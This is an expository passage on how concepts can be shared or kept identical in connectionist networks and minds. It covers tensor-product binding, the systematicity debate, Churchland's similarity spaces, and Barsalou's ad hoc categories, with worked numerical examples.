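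Suppose that "cat" activates $u$ middle units, that each of them responds to $w$ words, and that some component which is not part of the meaning of "cat" belongs to a proportion $p$ of words. Each unit responds to $w-1$ words besides "cat", and the chance that none of these has the component is $(1-p)^{w-1}$. The chance that at least one has it is 1 minus that figure. For an error, this must happen at every active unit, so the probability of an error is

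$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right]^u$$

If 10 units are active, each unit serves 20 words, and a component belongs to 1% of words, the chance of an error is about 1 in 40 million. If the component belonged to 20% of words, the chance would be about 86%. Sharing therefore works well when each meaning uses only a small fraction of the available components.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network with 20 middle units to link 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings. It eventually gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, whereas it would have destroyed the network's knowledge of one word if each unit had stood for a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word. Some people with brain damage make similar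 errors, such as reading "peach" aloud as "apricot". Hinton and colleagues suggest that the written word produces roughly the right activity, and that interactions among the units for meaning then turn this activity into the exact pattern for a different word.

The same process normally helps keep a concept constant. If slightly different inputs all lead the network to settle into one pattern, its final states vary less than the inputs did. A network with no stored symbols could therefore produce something close to a discrete, repeatable item.

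Similar concepts usually have overlapping patterns, which lets a network apply what it learns about one to another. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, which changes the connections from the units in its chimpanzee pattern. Many of those units also belong to the gorilla pattern, so the network treats gorillas as more likely to like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it should infer that the taste is probably peculiar to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues point out that this inference requires part of the pattern to be identical for all apes, not merely similar. The network can then weaken the link between onions and the shared part while keeping the link to the part specific to chimpanzees.

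Patterns for terriers and wolfhounds could likewise contain an identical part for dogs, so a distributed representation can include something that stays exactly the same. This part would recur whatever breed Ruth or Omar was thinking about. That is close to what Fodor wanted, except that the part would consist of many units that also help to represent other things. Hinton and colleagues present distributed patterns as a way to implement more abstract theories of knowledge, not as an alternative to them. Smolensky departs further from Fodor.

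### Coffee with and without the cup

In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn suggested finding the representation of coffee in a connectionist network by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky worked through the suggestion with a deliberately crude list of properties, each with its own unit. For the cup with coffee, the active units stand for properties such as brown liquid with a flat top, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, a burnt smell, and an upright container with a handle. Subtracting the pattern for the empty cup removes the container and its handle but leaves the other properties, including brown liquid touching porcelain, so the result represents coffee as it is in a cup.

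Smolensky notes that one could just as well start with a can, a tree or a man, and that each would give a quite different pattern for coffee. He lists properties only for the cup, but some invented ones show how far apart the results could be:

| Starting point | Properties left for coffee |
|---|---|
| Cup | brown, burnt smell, hot liquid, liquid touching porcelain |
| Can of roasted beans | brown, burnt smell, seeds, seeds touching metal |
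| Coffee tree | seeds, red skin, sweet pulp, attached to a twig |

If an active unit counts as 1 and an inactive unit as 0, the cosine similarity of two of these patterns is the number of properties they share divided by 4. The similarity is 0.5 for the cup and the can, 0.25 for the can and the tree, and 0 for the cup and the tree, although the cup and tree patterns both represent coffee.

Smolensky concludes that the coffee patterns have a family resemblance, sharing properties in overlapping ways, and that none of them is the concept of coffee independent of context. He writes that the context of a symbol in a symbolic theory consists of the other symbols around it, whereas in his theory the context is inside the symbol and changes its make-up. He also regards the division into cup and coffee as approximate, because a property like brown liquid touching porcelain belongs to the two together.

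Smolensky's explanation of how thinking copes with this variation is that the common parts of the patterns have common effects on later processing. Patterns that are roughly the same can then do nearly the same job as an exactly repeated symbol. This is plausible, but overall similarity can't be what makes them all patterns for coffee. Tea in a cup is also brown, hot and in contact with porcelain. If its pattern has just those three properties, its cosine similarity with coffee in a cup is

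$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.87$$

Coffee in a can scores only 0.5. If the network grouped patterns by overall similarity, it would group coffee in a cup with tea sooner than with coffee in a can. Smolensky could reply that some properties, such as the burnt smell, affect later processing more than others. But then the patterns would belong together because of their effects, and he would need to say which effects matter. Fodor put much the same question to people who identify concepts by the inferences those concepts support.

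The result also depends on which properties the units stand for. Smolensky says the units should really stand for something finer than properties like "hot liquid", and at that level all the coffee patterns might have a part in common. His example shows that a network could use a concept without any constant pattern for it, but it doesn't show that networks or brains generally work this way.

### The problem of who loves whom

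Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known objection to connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It starts from the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor explains this by saying that both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different arrangement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* states the assumption that complex mental symbols have simpler ones as literal parts, either in space, as in a written sentence, or in time, as in a spoken one.

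If a network has one unit for each concept and represents a thought by activating the units for John, the girl and loving, it can't distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the same problem remains if each concept is a pattern over a cluster of units. In their view, connectionists must either leave systematicity unexplained or build a system of symbols out of units, in which case connectionism describes only the hardware that implements Fodor's theory of thought.

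Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rules out too much. One can build a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of connectionist units. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that such a network could combine concepts properly, but nothing in their argument exempts it. Chalmers thinks they mistakenly assume that each concept has its own fixed set of units. If the pattern for John can change with John's place in the thought, a network can distinguish John loving someone from John being loved.

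### Binding a concept to its place in a thought

Hinton and colleagues had already proposed that a network combine a thing's identity and its role into one pattern. They noted that the combined pattern would not contain the identity's pattern as a part. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* gives a general mathematical method for this. It treats a structured thought as a set of roles, such as lover and loved, each with a filler. Roles and fillers are both vectors. Each unit in the combined pattern multiplies one entry of a filler by one entry of its role, and the network adds the results for all the role-filler pairs. Smolensky's earlier paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, explains that roles and fillers can both be fully distributed.

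Two people, A and B, are enough to show how it works. Let the fillers be A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and use the same two vectors for the roles, with (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved. (A fuller version would also give "loves" a role.) To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each entry of the filler by each entry of the role and writes the products in a grid, with one row for each entry of the filler. For "A loves B", one binds A to the lover role and B to the loved role, then adds the two grids:

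$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For "B loves A", the fillers change places:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first result is the identity matrix, and the second is its mirror image. The same four units therefore represent both thoughts without confusing them. To find out who the lover is, one multiplies the grid by the lover vector. This means taking each row, multiplying its entries by the matching entries of (1, 0), and adding up:

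$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=A \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=B$$

The fillers can be recovered exactly because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the role vectors overlapped, the result for the lover would also include some of the loved person. Using an adjusted vector in place of the role vector can remove this error, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than entries in each role vector, the fillers can't all be recovered exactly.

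While the whole thought is active, A activates the top left unit in the grid as lover and the top right unit as loved. Written as lists, these patterns are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their cosine similarity is 0. They have less in common than the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can, but multiplying each by the appropriate role vector gives exactly (1, 0).

### Parts that are recoverable but not present

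Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this isn't enough in their reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). As Chalmers describes their position, a process can respond to the structure of a thought only if the parts are explicitly present whenever the whole is. In the written sentence "A loves B", the letter A is on the page. In Smolensky's grid, the vector (1, 0) is only what a certain multiplication would produce. Fodor and McLaughlin called such components "imaginary" and argued that they therefore can't cause anything.

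A small change to the example makes their complaint clearer. Let A be (0.6, 0.8) and B be (0.8, −0.6), and again use the same vectors for the roles. The grid for "A loves B" is now

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Different fillers produce the same grid as before, so the activity of the four units doesn't determine which parts went into it. Smolensky could answer that the connections in any particular network fix the role vectors, and with them the parts. That removes the ambiguity, but then the parts depend on both the grid and the connections.

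Chalmers ran an experiment to show that a network can respond to structure without first extracting the parts. He used 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each of three positions, and the 125 matching passives. One network learned to compress each sentence into the activity of 13 units and rebuild it from that activity. A second network, trained on 75 of the pairs, learned to turn the compressed form of an active sentence directly into that of its passive. When Chalmers tested it on the other 50 active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. Results were also perfect on the reverse task, from passive to active.

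The experiment is fairly narrow. All the sentences had the same form, and the compressing network had already trained on the test sentences, so only the change to the passive was new. Chalmers also admits that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn such a rule. The second network might also partly separate the words in its own middle layer, and a perfect score can't rule that out. But the claim that distributed patterns cannot support such operations is very general, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. If Chalmers is right about what the network does, it uses the position of "John" correctly even though the compressed sentences contain no fixed pattern for John.

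Fodor and McLaughlin had another argument that would apply even if the experiment succeeded completely. They accepted that Smolensky might wire a network so that it could represent A's loving B only if it could also represent B's loving A. But he could equally wire a network so that the first ability came with some unrelated ability. Human thought is always systematic, and they wanted to know why it has to be. Hadley remarks that if their analysis is correct, other connectionist systems of the time would probably do no better than Smolensky's.

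Chalmers replies that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He argues that the question is whether normal development reliably produces systematic minds, and he concedes that connectionists had no account of that. The demand for an explanation seems fair, but symbols alone don't provide one. A programmer could write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John", so Fodor also needs to assume that the mind can combine its symbols freely. The dispute was still open in 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* reported no known case of a major supporter of the classical view conceding in print that connectionists had given a non-classical explanation of systematicity.

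### Is recoverable enough for the same concept?

Van Gelder distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. A representation is concatenative if it contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. It is functionally compositional if there are reliable ways to build it from its parts and to get them back. Van Gelder argues that connectionist representations can be functionally compositional without implementing Fodor's language of thought.

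If any method of recovery counts, recovery is too weak a test for having the same concept. Someone with the key can recover the word "dog" from an encrypted letter, but a reader without it can't learn anything about dogs from the letter. With a big enough lookup table, one could recover almost anything from anything. The test would be stronger if a single method had to recover the part from many different wholes, including new ones, and if the network's behavior had to depend on the recovered part. Tensor-product binding meets the first condition, since the same lover vector works for every filler. Whether it meets the second depends on how the rest of the network uses the grid.

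A network that met both conditions could understand "brown cat" from its experience of brown dogs and black cats. It could also use something it learned about Rex on Monday in an inference on Tuesday. For these purposes it seems reasonable to say that it used the same concept each time, because the content stayed the same and the concept played the same role in its thinking. The network would still lack the item that Fodor believed recurs unchanged inside each complex thought. Aydede's *Language of Thought* discusses whether models like Smolensky's are really non-classical. Part of that dispute is about how strictly to define a language of thought, since recoverable parts and rules that respond to structure already explain much of what Fodor wanted it to explain.

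In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that whether biological thinking uses language-like representations depends on how neural hardware works. He concludes that the evidence rules out Fodor's classical version of the language of thought and gives the most support to a nonclassical one. On that view, Fodor could be right that thought has a language-like structure but wrong about the kind of symbols it uses.

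Language models now turn active sentences into passives, and swap subject and object, in a far wider range of sentences than Chalmers used. This makes it hard to argue that networks can't combine concepts systematically at all, although Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a network could do so by implementing symbols. We can't tell from fluent sentences whether a model implements symbols, because a model that uses the same vector for "dog" in every sentence and one that builds a different vector each time could both write the same correct passive.

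## Sameness as position in a space of similarities

Two networks can have quite different vectors for "dog" and still both place dogs closer to wolves than to cars. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that sharing a concept consists in having similarity relations that match in this way. He describes a space with one dimension for each unit in a network, or for each neuron in some part of a brain, so that any pattern of activity is a single point. After training, a network's points for different dogs tend to lie close together, with the points for wolves nearby and those for cars far away. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) identifies concepts with the points, regions or paths in such a space that matter to how the system works. On this view, Ruth and Omar share the concept of a dog if it is related to their other concepts in similar ways.

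Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate the idea with a space that an irregular surface divides in two. Each part is a concept, with a prototype at its centre. One of Churchland's examples was a network that learned to recognise eleven people from photographs. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, reports that the network's activity fell into one region for faces and another for scenes without faces, and that the face region divided into male and female regions. A point midway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to a face of ambiguous gender, so position gave more detail than the category alone.

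Unlike Fodor's theory, the proposal offers a standard for comparing concepts in different minds that doesn't require matching symbols. It can also distinguish Ruth's two concepts of the neighbour's dog, because her concept of the friendly dog is presumably close to her concept of a pet, and her concept of the animal that howls is closer to her concept of a wolf.

### The problem of matching dimensions

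In his early work Churchland gave each dimension its own meaning. Townsend reproduces a colour space in which each axis stands for a range of wavelengths, and a colour's position along the axes determines which colour it is. Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this view, under the name "state-space semantics", in *Holism* (1992). Suppose Ruth and Omar both represent dogs at the point (0.5, 0.9). If Ruth's axes stand for size and friendliness, and Omar's for weight and loudness, the matching numbers are a coincidence. The two spaces are comparable only if their dimensions mean the same, but the theory was supposed to work without a standard for sameness of meaning. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote the verdict that this is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

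In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) ask why we should classify apples by their place in a space of colours, rather than red by its place in a space of fruits. They also argue that the dimensions can't get their meaning from positions in the space, since those positions depend on the dimensions. If a causal connection to red things gives the redness dimension its meaning, then a causal connection to dogs could do the same for DOG, and we wouldn't need its position in the space to explain what it means.

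People's spaces also differ in which dimensions they have. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for closeness to that city. The idea of a vector does not determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are, given this difference.

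Fodor had found the same difficulty in the theory that every inference involving a concept helps determine its content. Both theories are forms of holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, accepts that holism has such problems in principle but argues that it can avoid them in practice. That seems a reasonable hope if most people's systems of concepts are nearly alike, but showing this requires a way to measure their similarity.

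### Distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell agree with Churchland that a representation's relations to other representations determine its content. They deny that anyone has to match dimensions in order to compare those relations, because distances between points will do instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Give two networks the same inputs and record each network's activation vector for every input.
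2. Within each network, calculate the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose that one network has two units and represents a dog as (0, 0), a wolf as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 3). Another has three units and represents them as (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Cosine similarity can't compare a list of two numbers with a list of three, but the distances are easy to compare:

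| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 3 | 6 |
| Wolf and car | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ | $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$ |

If $d_i$ and $e_i$ are the distances for pair $i$ in the two networks, and $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ are their averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}}$$

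Every distance in the second network is twice the matching distance in the first, so $r = 1$. This comparison doesn't require knowing what any unit stands for. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole arrangement of points doesn't change its distances, and overall scale doesn't affect the correlation. This is useful because two networks can differ in all these ways and still represent the same things as similar.

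The correlation ignores rather more than scale, however. Suppose that a third network has distances of 11, 13 and 13.16. Each is exactly 10 more than in the first network, so the correlation is again 1. Yet the first network puts a dog three times as far from a car as from a wolf, and the third puts it only 18% farther. Churchland uses a different measure, which takes the difference between two matching distances as a fraction of their sum, averages these fractions over all the pairs and subtracts the average from 1:

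$$\text{SIM} = 1 - \text{average}\left(\frac{|d_i - e_i|}{d_i + e_i}\right)$$

This gives the third network a suitably low score of 0.31 against the first. The second network's arrangement has the same shape as the first's, but it scores only 0.67 because doubling every distance makes every fraction 1/3. Rescaling the networks beforehand would fix this. Townsend tried both measures on a range of cases, found that they could disagree, and preferred the correlation.

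Neuroscientists have adopted much the same approach. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against measurements of brain activity, but it is hard to say which unit of a model corresponds to which measurement. Comparing similarities avoids that question. Many such measures now exist, but according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, it is still unclear what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

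### Networks that learned to name colours

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of the light from each sample at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they presented the samples in four ways:

- The "real" encoding gave the network 12 measurements as numbers between 0 and 1.
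- The "binary" encoding turned each of the 12 into eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five units, with the most activity in those nearest its value.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the measurements and gave only the sample's serial number, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three units in the middle layer and different random starting weights. The 627 samples gave 196,251 pairwise distances to compare for each network. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

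A second experiment varied the size of the middle layer from one unit to ten and used only two encodings, real and sequential. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same encoding agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.934. Distances in the middle layer had an average correlation with distances between the inputs of only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

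This is good evidence that networks of different sizes, with different weights, can arrive at similar arrangements. The evidence about different senses is weaker, because three of the "species" sensed colours in related ways before any training: the real and gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The sequential networks are a better test. In the second experiment their correlation with the real networks was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Even the sequential encoding carried some information about colour, because the samples were numbered in order of colour and a low number meant red.

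### What a high correlation can hide

All these networks learned the same five labels, and this alone could produce much of the agreement. Suppose that two networks each put all the samples of one colour at a single point. With five colours of about equal size, roughly a fifth of the distances are then 0. Let the others average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and suppose that the two networks disagree completely about which colours are closer together. The expected correlation is approximately

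$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.2}{0.24} \approx 0.83$$

Two networks could therefore score above 0.8 even if one places red closer to purple and the other places it closer to green, as long as both classify the same samples as red. This is a serious gap for Churchland's purposes, because in his theory a concept's relations to other concepts make it the concept it is.

Townsend found this pattern in networks that learned to identify people in photographs. Each network had between 5 and 25 middle units and learned from one of two collections of faces. Over all the photographs, the average correlation between networks was 0.83 for one collection and 0.74 for the other. When Townsend averaged each network's vectors for each person and compared the distances between these averages, the correlation dropped to 0.07 for both collections. The networks could tell the people apart, but the similarities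 between people in one network were almost unrelated to those in another.

With 80 middle units, the correlations between the averages rose to 0.81 and 0.82. Townsend also trained colour networks, which developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgments of colour. So the agreement that Laakso and Cottrell found may well go beyond the labels, but their correlations don't show how far.

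Another objection is that the method requires both networks to receive the same inputs. Garzón pointed out in 2003 that people generally learn a concept from different examples, just as Ruth and Omar have met different dogs. Townsend suggests comparing the averages for each category, which can come from different examples. This works as long as somebody already knows which of Ruth's and Omar's points are for dogs.

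### Is similar content enough?

In their 1999 reply, Fodor and Lepore argue that a notion of similar content would be of little use even if somebody had one. Unlike identity, they say, similarity is always similarity in some respect, and the respect can matter.

One of their arguments concerns truth. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" expressed a range of properties similar to being dead, the sentence could be true while Nixon was comatose on his deathbed. Settling for rough truth doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

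A defender of Churchland need not accept the theory criticized here. Ruth's and Omar's concepts can have different exact conditions for being true of something, while similarity matters only when comparing the two people. But then something other than similarity has to determine each condition. If Omar's belief about hyenas moves his concept to a slightly different position, the similarity theorist also needs an account of reference to say that he is still wrong about dogs.

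Fodor and Lepore argue that, because a language has infinitely many sentences, a finite set of rules must translate words and build up sentences from them. In line with Fodor's case for composition, they claim that similarity gets lost in this process. Cats are similar to leopards, and leopards are similar to explosions in being dangerous, but cats are not similar to explosions. This example depends on changing the respect in which things are compared halfway through. Within a single space, errors need not grow so much. Suppose that the vector for a phrase is the sum of the vectors for its words. If a translation misplaces each of two words by at most 0.1, it misplaces the phrase by at most 0.2. Translators probably expect to preserve meaning only approximately anyway. Errors could add up further in long sentences, and other ways of combining words might magnify them, but Fodor and Lepore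 do not show that this must happen.

The argument about action is the strongest of these. Someone who wants something and believes that only a certain action will get it will usually try that action. This explanation works only if the desire and the belief are about the same thing. Similarity is not enough, since a person who wants a diamond won't pay the same for a zircon made to resemble one. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a tiger can look very much like one without, and that a good part of what minds are for is telling such situations apart.

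This shows that Ruth's reasoning can't run on similarity alone. If she wants a dog and believes there is a wolf in the shed, she does not fetch it a collar, even though her concepts of dog and wolf are similar. Churchland can allow for this, because on his account a concept can be a region with boundaries. When two of Ruth's patterns fall on the same side of a boundary, and her later reasoning treats them alike, they count as the same concept for that purpose. Which differences matter depends on her own brain. Sameness within one thinker is then exact enough for the explanation, even though the patterns differ.

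The demand for sameness is weaker between thinkers. "People who want a dog, and believe that the shelter is the only place to get one, go to the shelter" can be true of both Ruth and Omar if each has a desire and a belief that fit together. Their concepts only have to be close enough for one sentence to describe both people. That is easy to accept when the disagreement is about hyenas. The generalisation will have an exception when somebody's concept is too far from the usual one, but psychological laws have exceptions anyway, as Fodor himself said of Oedipus.

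### Are matching spaces matching contents?

In the second half of their 1999 reply, Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of confusing semantic spaces, whose dimensions stand for properties such as hardness, with neural spaces, whose dimensions are each the activity of one neuron. They say Laakso and Cottrell have at most explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. That question has nothing special to do with meaning, since one can equally ask how a tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers.

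They support this with a case in which two people place rocks in the same position for hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also has a dimension for being animate and thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. It seems wrong to call the two people's concepts of rocks the same, even though the first person's whole space fits inside the second's.

The case works against anyone who compares only the dimensions that two people share. It works less well against a comparison of all the distances. Say that the first person puts a rock 1 unit from a brick, and both of these 3 units from a turtle. The second person agrees on the shared dimensions but also scores the brick 0, the turtle 3 and the rock 4 for being animate. By Pythagoras's theorem, the three distances change as follows:

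| Pair | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and brick | 1 | $\sqrt{1^2+4^2} \approx 4.12$ |
| Rock and turtle | 3 | $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 3.16$ |
| Brick and turtle | 3 | $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.24$ |

The correlation between the columns is about −0.41, so the method detects the strange belief very clearly. For Nebraska, it also gives a degree of difference. It doesn't set a limit on how much difference is too much, but a theory on which concepts are shared by degrees doesn't need a sharp limit.

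The more general complaint is harder to answer. Laakso and Cottrell show how to compare two activation spaces, which answers the charge that nobody could, but they assume without establishing that closeness in such a space captures content. Churchland replies that his measure picks out an abstract pattern, not a whole brain state. Two systems could share this pattern even if every connection in them differed, or if they weren't brains, and he thinks a semantic state should be abstract in this way. That makes the pattern a reasonable candidate for content, but many abstract patterns in a brain have nothing to do with meaning.

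Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a practical version of the same worry, arguing that comparisons of similarity structure can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a system works. For example, if all the dogs in a set of photographs are fluffy and nothing else is, the similarity structures of a network that detects dogs and a network that detects fluffiness could have a correlation of 1.

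### Two concepts with the same distances

Laakso and Cottrell know which points to compare because the same colour sample caused both. This relies on a causal connection to the world, which is how Fodor fixes content. Evan Tiffany complained that it looked like cheating in a theory on which relations inside the head are supposed to be enough. Churchland responds with a way to match the points without using their causes. He suggests joining the prototype points in each space to make a solid figure and laying the longest edge of one figure along the longest edge of the other. He would then rotate one of them until the remaining corners coincide, and try its mirror image as well. If the figures are identical and irregular, there is only one perfect fit, which determines which concept corresponds to which. For real networks one takes the best available fit, and the paired concepts are similar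 rather than identical.

Matching concepts by their distances becomes ambiguous if two concepts in one space have the same pattern of distances. If the car in the first network moves from (0, 3) to (0.5, 3), the dog at (0, 0) and the wolf at (1, 0) are both about 3.04 from the car and 1 from each other. Swapping the dog and the wolf then changes no distance, so the geometry doesn't determine which is the concept of a dog and which is the concept of a wolf. If Ruth and Omar both had this arrangement, pairing her concept of a dog with his concept of a wolf would be just as correct as pairing it with his concept of a dog.

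Churchland admits this and calls it a rare case of "translational indeterminacy". He compares it to a drawing of a bearded face that looks the same upside down, because the hair turns into the beard. He argues that such symmetry is very unlikely in a large network, where millions of connections all have different strengths.

Exact symmetry is probably as rare as he says, but near-symmetry is enough to cause problems. If we deliberately mismatch the original networks, pairing the first network's dog with the second network's wolf and the first's wolf with the second's dog, the distances 1, 3 and 3.16 line up with 2, 6.32 and 6. The correlation is 0.99, compared with 1 for the right match, so a little measurement noise could easily make the wrong match score higher. Similar concepts are the most likely to have similar distances to everything else, so the method is least reliable at distinguishing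 concepts like dog and wolf, which is where it is most needed.

More concepts should help. For example, a concept of a lead would break the tie because it would be closer to dogs than to wolves. Townsend describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers tried to identify what people were seeing from brain scans, using only the similarities among each person's patterns. They tried all 40,320 ways of labelling one person's eight patterns and kept the one that best fitted the average for other people, whose labels they knew. This method got 44 out of 48 labels right across six people. Similarities alone can therefore be enough to identify a good deal, at least for those categories.

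This doesn't help with concepts of different things that happen to form the same figure. Another network might have points for a cup, a mug and a volcano at distances of 1, 3 and 3.16. Without labels, its cup would match the first network's dog perfectly. Churchland could answer that an adult's whole system of concepts is too large and irregular for such a coincidence. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two would count as the same concept if the coincidence did occur, when one responds to cups and the other to animals.

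Putnam's duplicates suggest that even the distances between all of a person's concepts don't settle what she is thinking about. Ruth's double lives among an unrelated species that looks like dogs, but the distances between her concepts are the same as Ruth's. Churchland would say that the two women's concepts have the same sense, meaning the way a concept portrays the world, and he treats sense as more basic than reference. He can therefore explain why the two women reason alike, but he gives up the idea that position in the space settles which animals they are thinking about.

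One could combine the two approaches by letting causal connections fix a few points and distances fix the rest. Once we know which of Ruth's points stand for dogs and cars, her point for wolves is much easier to find. Fodor and Lepore would ask again why causal connections shouldn't fix all the points. A possible answer is that some concepts are connected to their objects only very indirectly. Ruth may know of an extinct kind of wolf from a single sentence in a book, and when she thinks about it, she relies mostly on its place among the animals she knows better.

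## Concepts put together afresh each time

Churchland's comparison needs a set of distances from each person, and it gives a single answer only if those distances stay the same. Ruth might judge dogs and wolves to be very alike while she listens to something howl, and not very alike while she is choosing a puppy. Some psychologists think the concept itself changes in such cases. In their view, Ruth puts together a concept of a dog whenever the topic comes up, using whichever of her many memories and pieces of information about dogs suit the situation, rather than retrieving a finished concept from memory.

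The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou did much of the early experimental work behind this view. He began with categories that hardly anyone could have stored in advance.

### Categories made up for a purpose

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) defines an ad hoc category as one that most people don't usually think of and that cuts across the clusters of properties that tend to occur together in the world. Birds are an obvious category because animals with feathers usually fly and build nests too. One of his ad hoc categories is things to take from one's home during a fire, such as children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. A dog and a stereo have very little in common except that their owner would want to save them.

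Psychologists already knew that ordinary categories have better and worse examples. People consider a chair more typical of furniture than a bookcase, and one explanation is that they compare both with a stored prototype. Barsalou tested whether the same is true of ad hoc categories. He gave 12 students short stories that each set up a goal. In one, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia and can't go on living in Las Vegas. The students ranked six options, including the mountains of South America and staying in Las Vegas, as ways to escape being killed. Across eight such categories, the average agreement between students' rankings was 0.87, where 0 means no agreement and 1 complete agreement. Among clear members of the categories alone, it was 0.54.

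Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as birds, fruit and furniture. Twenty students wrote down the first four examples of each that came to mind. Another 24 judged how typical some of these examples were, half by rating and half by ranking. A further 12 listed as many examples as they could in 15 seconds.

| Measure (average per category) | Common | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|
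| Different examples among the 80 that students gave | 20.33 | 37.00 |
| Students who gave the most popular example | 84% | 56% |
| Examples that one student listed in 15 seconds | 5.67 | 4.22 |
| Correlation between two students' typicality ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The students agreed about typicality as much for ad hoc categories as for common ones. Few of them can already have had a ranking of ways to escape the Mafia, so they presumably worked one out by comparing each option with the goal. Barsalou inferred that the same process produces typicality judgements for every category. If so, the fact that people rank some dogs as more typical than others is poor evidence that they store a prototype of a dog.

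The first three rows suggest a difference in memory. Barsalou considered whether the ad hoc categories had more members to choose from. But most of the common categories had an example that nearly everybody gave, and the ad hoc ones had none, so he thought familiarity mattered too. At this stage he still assumed that people had stored concepts for ordinary categories. He also expected that an ad hoc category could become well established in memory through frequent use, as "things to save from a burning house" might for a firefighter.

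### How far people agree with themselves

A correlation of 0.50 between two people is much lower than the figures of about 0.9 that Eleanor Rosch and others had reported for common categories. Barsalou's *The Instability of Graded Structure* (1987), as a blog post of 2012 summarises it, puts the difference down to method. The earlier studies had compared the average ratings of whole groups, and averaging removes most of what is peculiar to individuals. If two individuals' ratings have an average correlation of $r$, and each group has $k$ people, the expected correlation between the averages of two groups is

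$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and ten people in each group, $R = 5/5.5 \approx 0.91$, so both figures can be right. A population can have a very stable ranking of birds or fruit even if any two members disagree a good deal.

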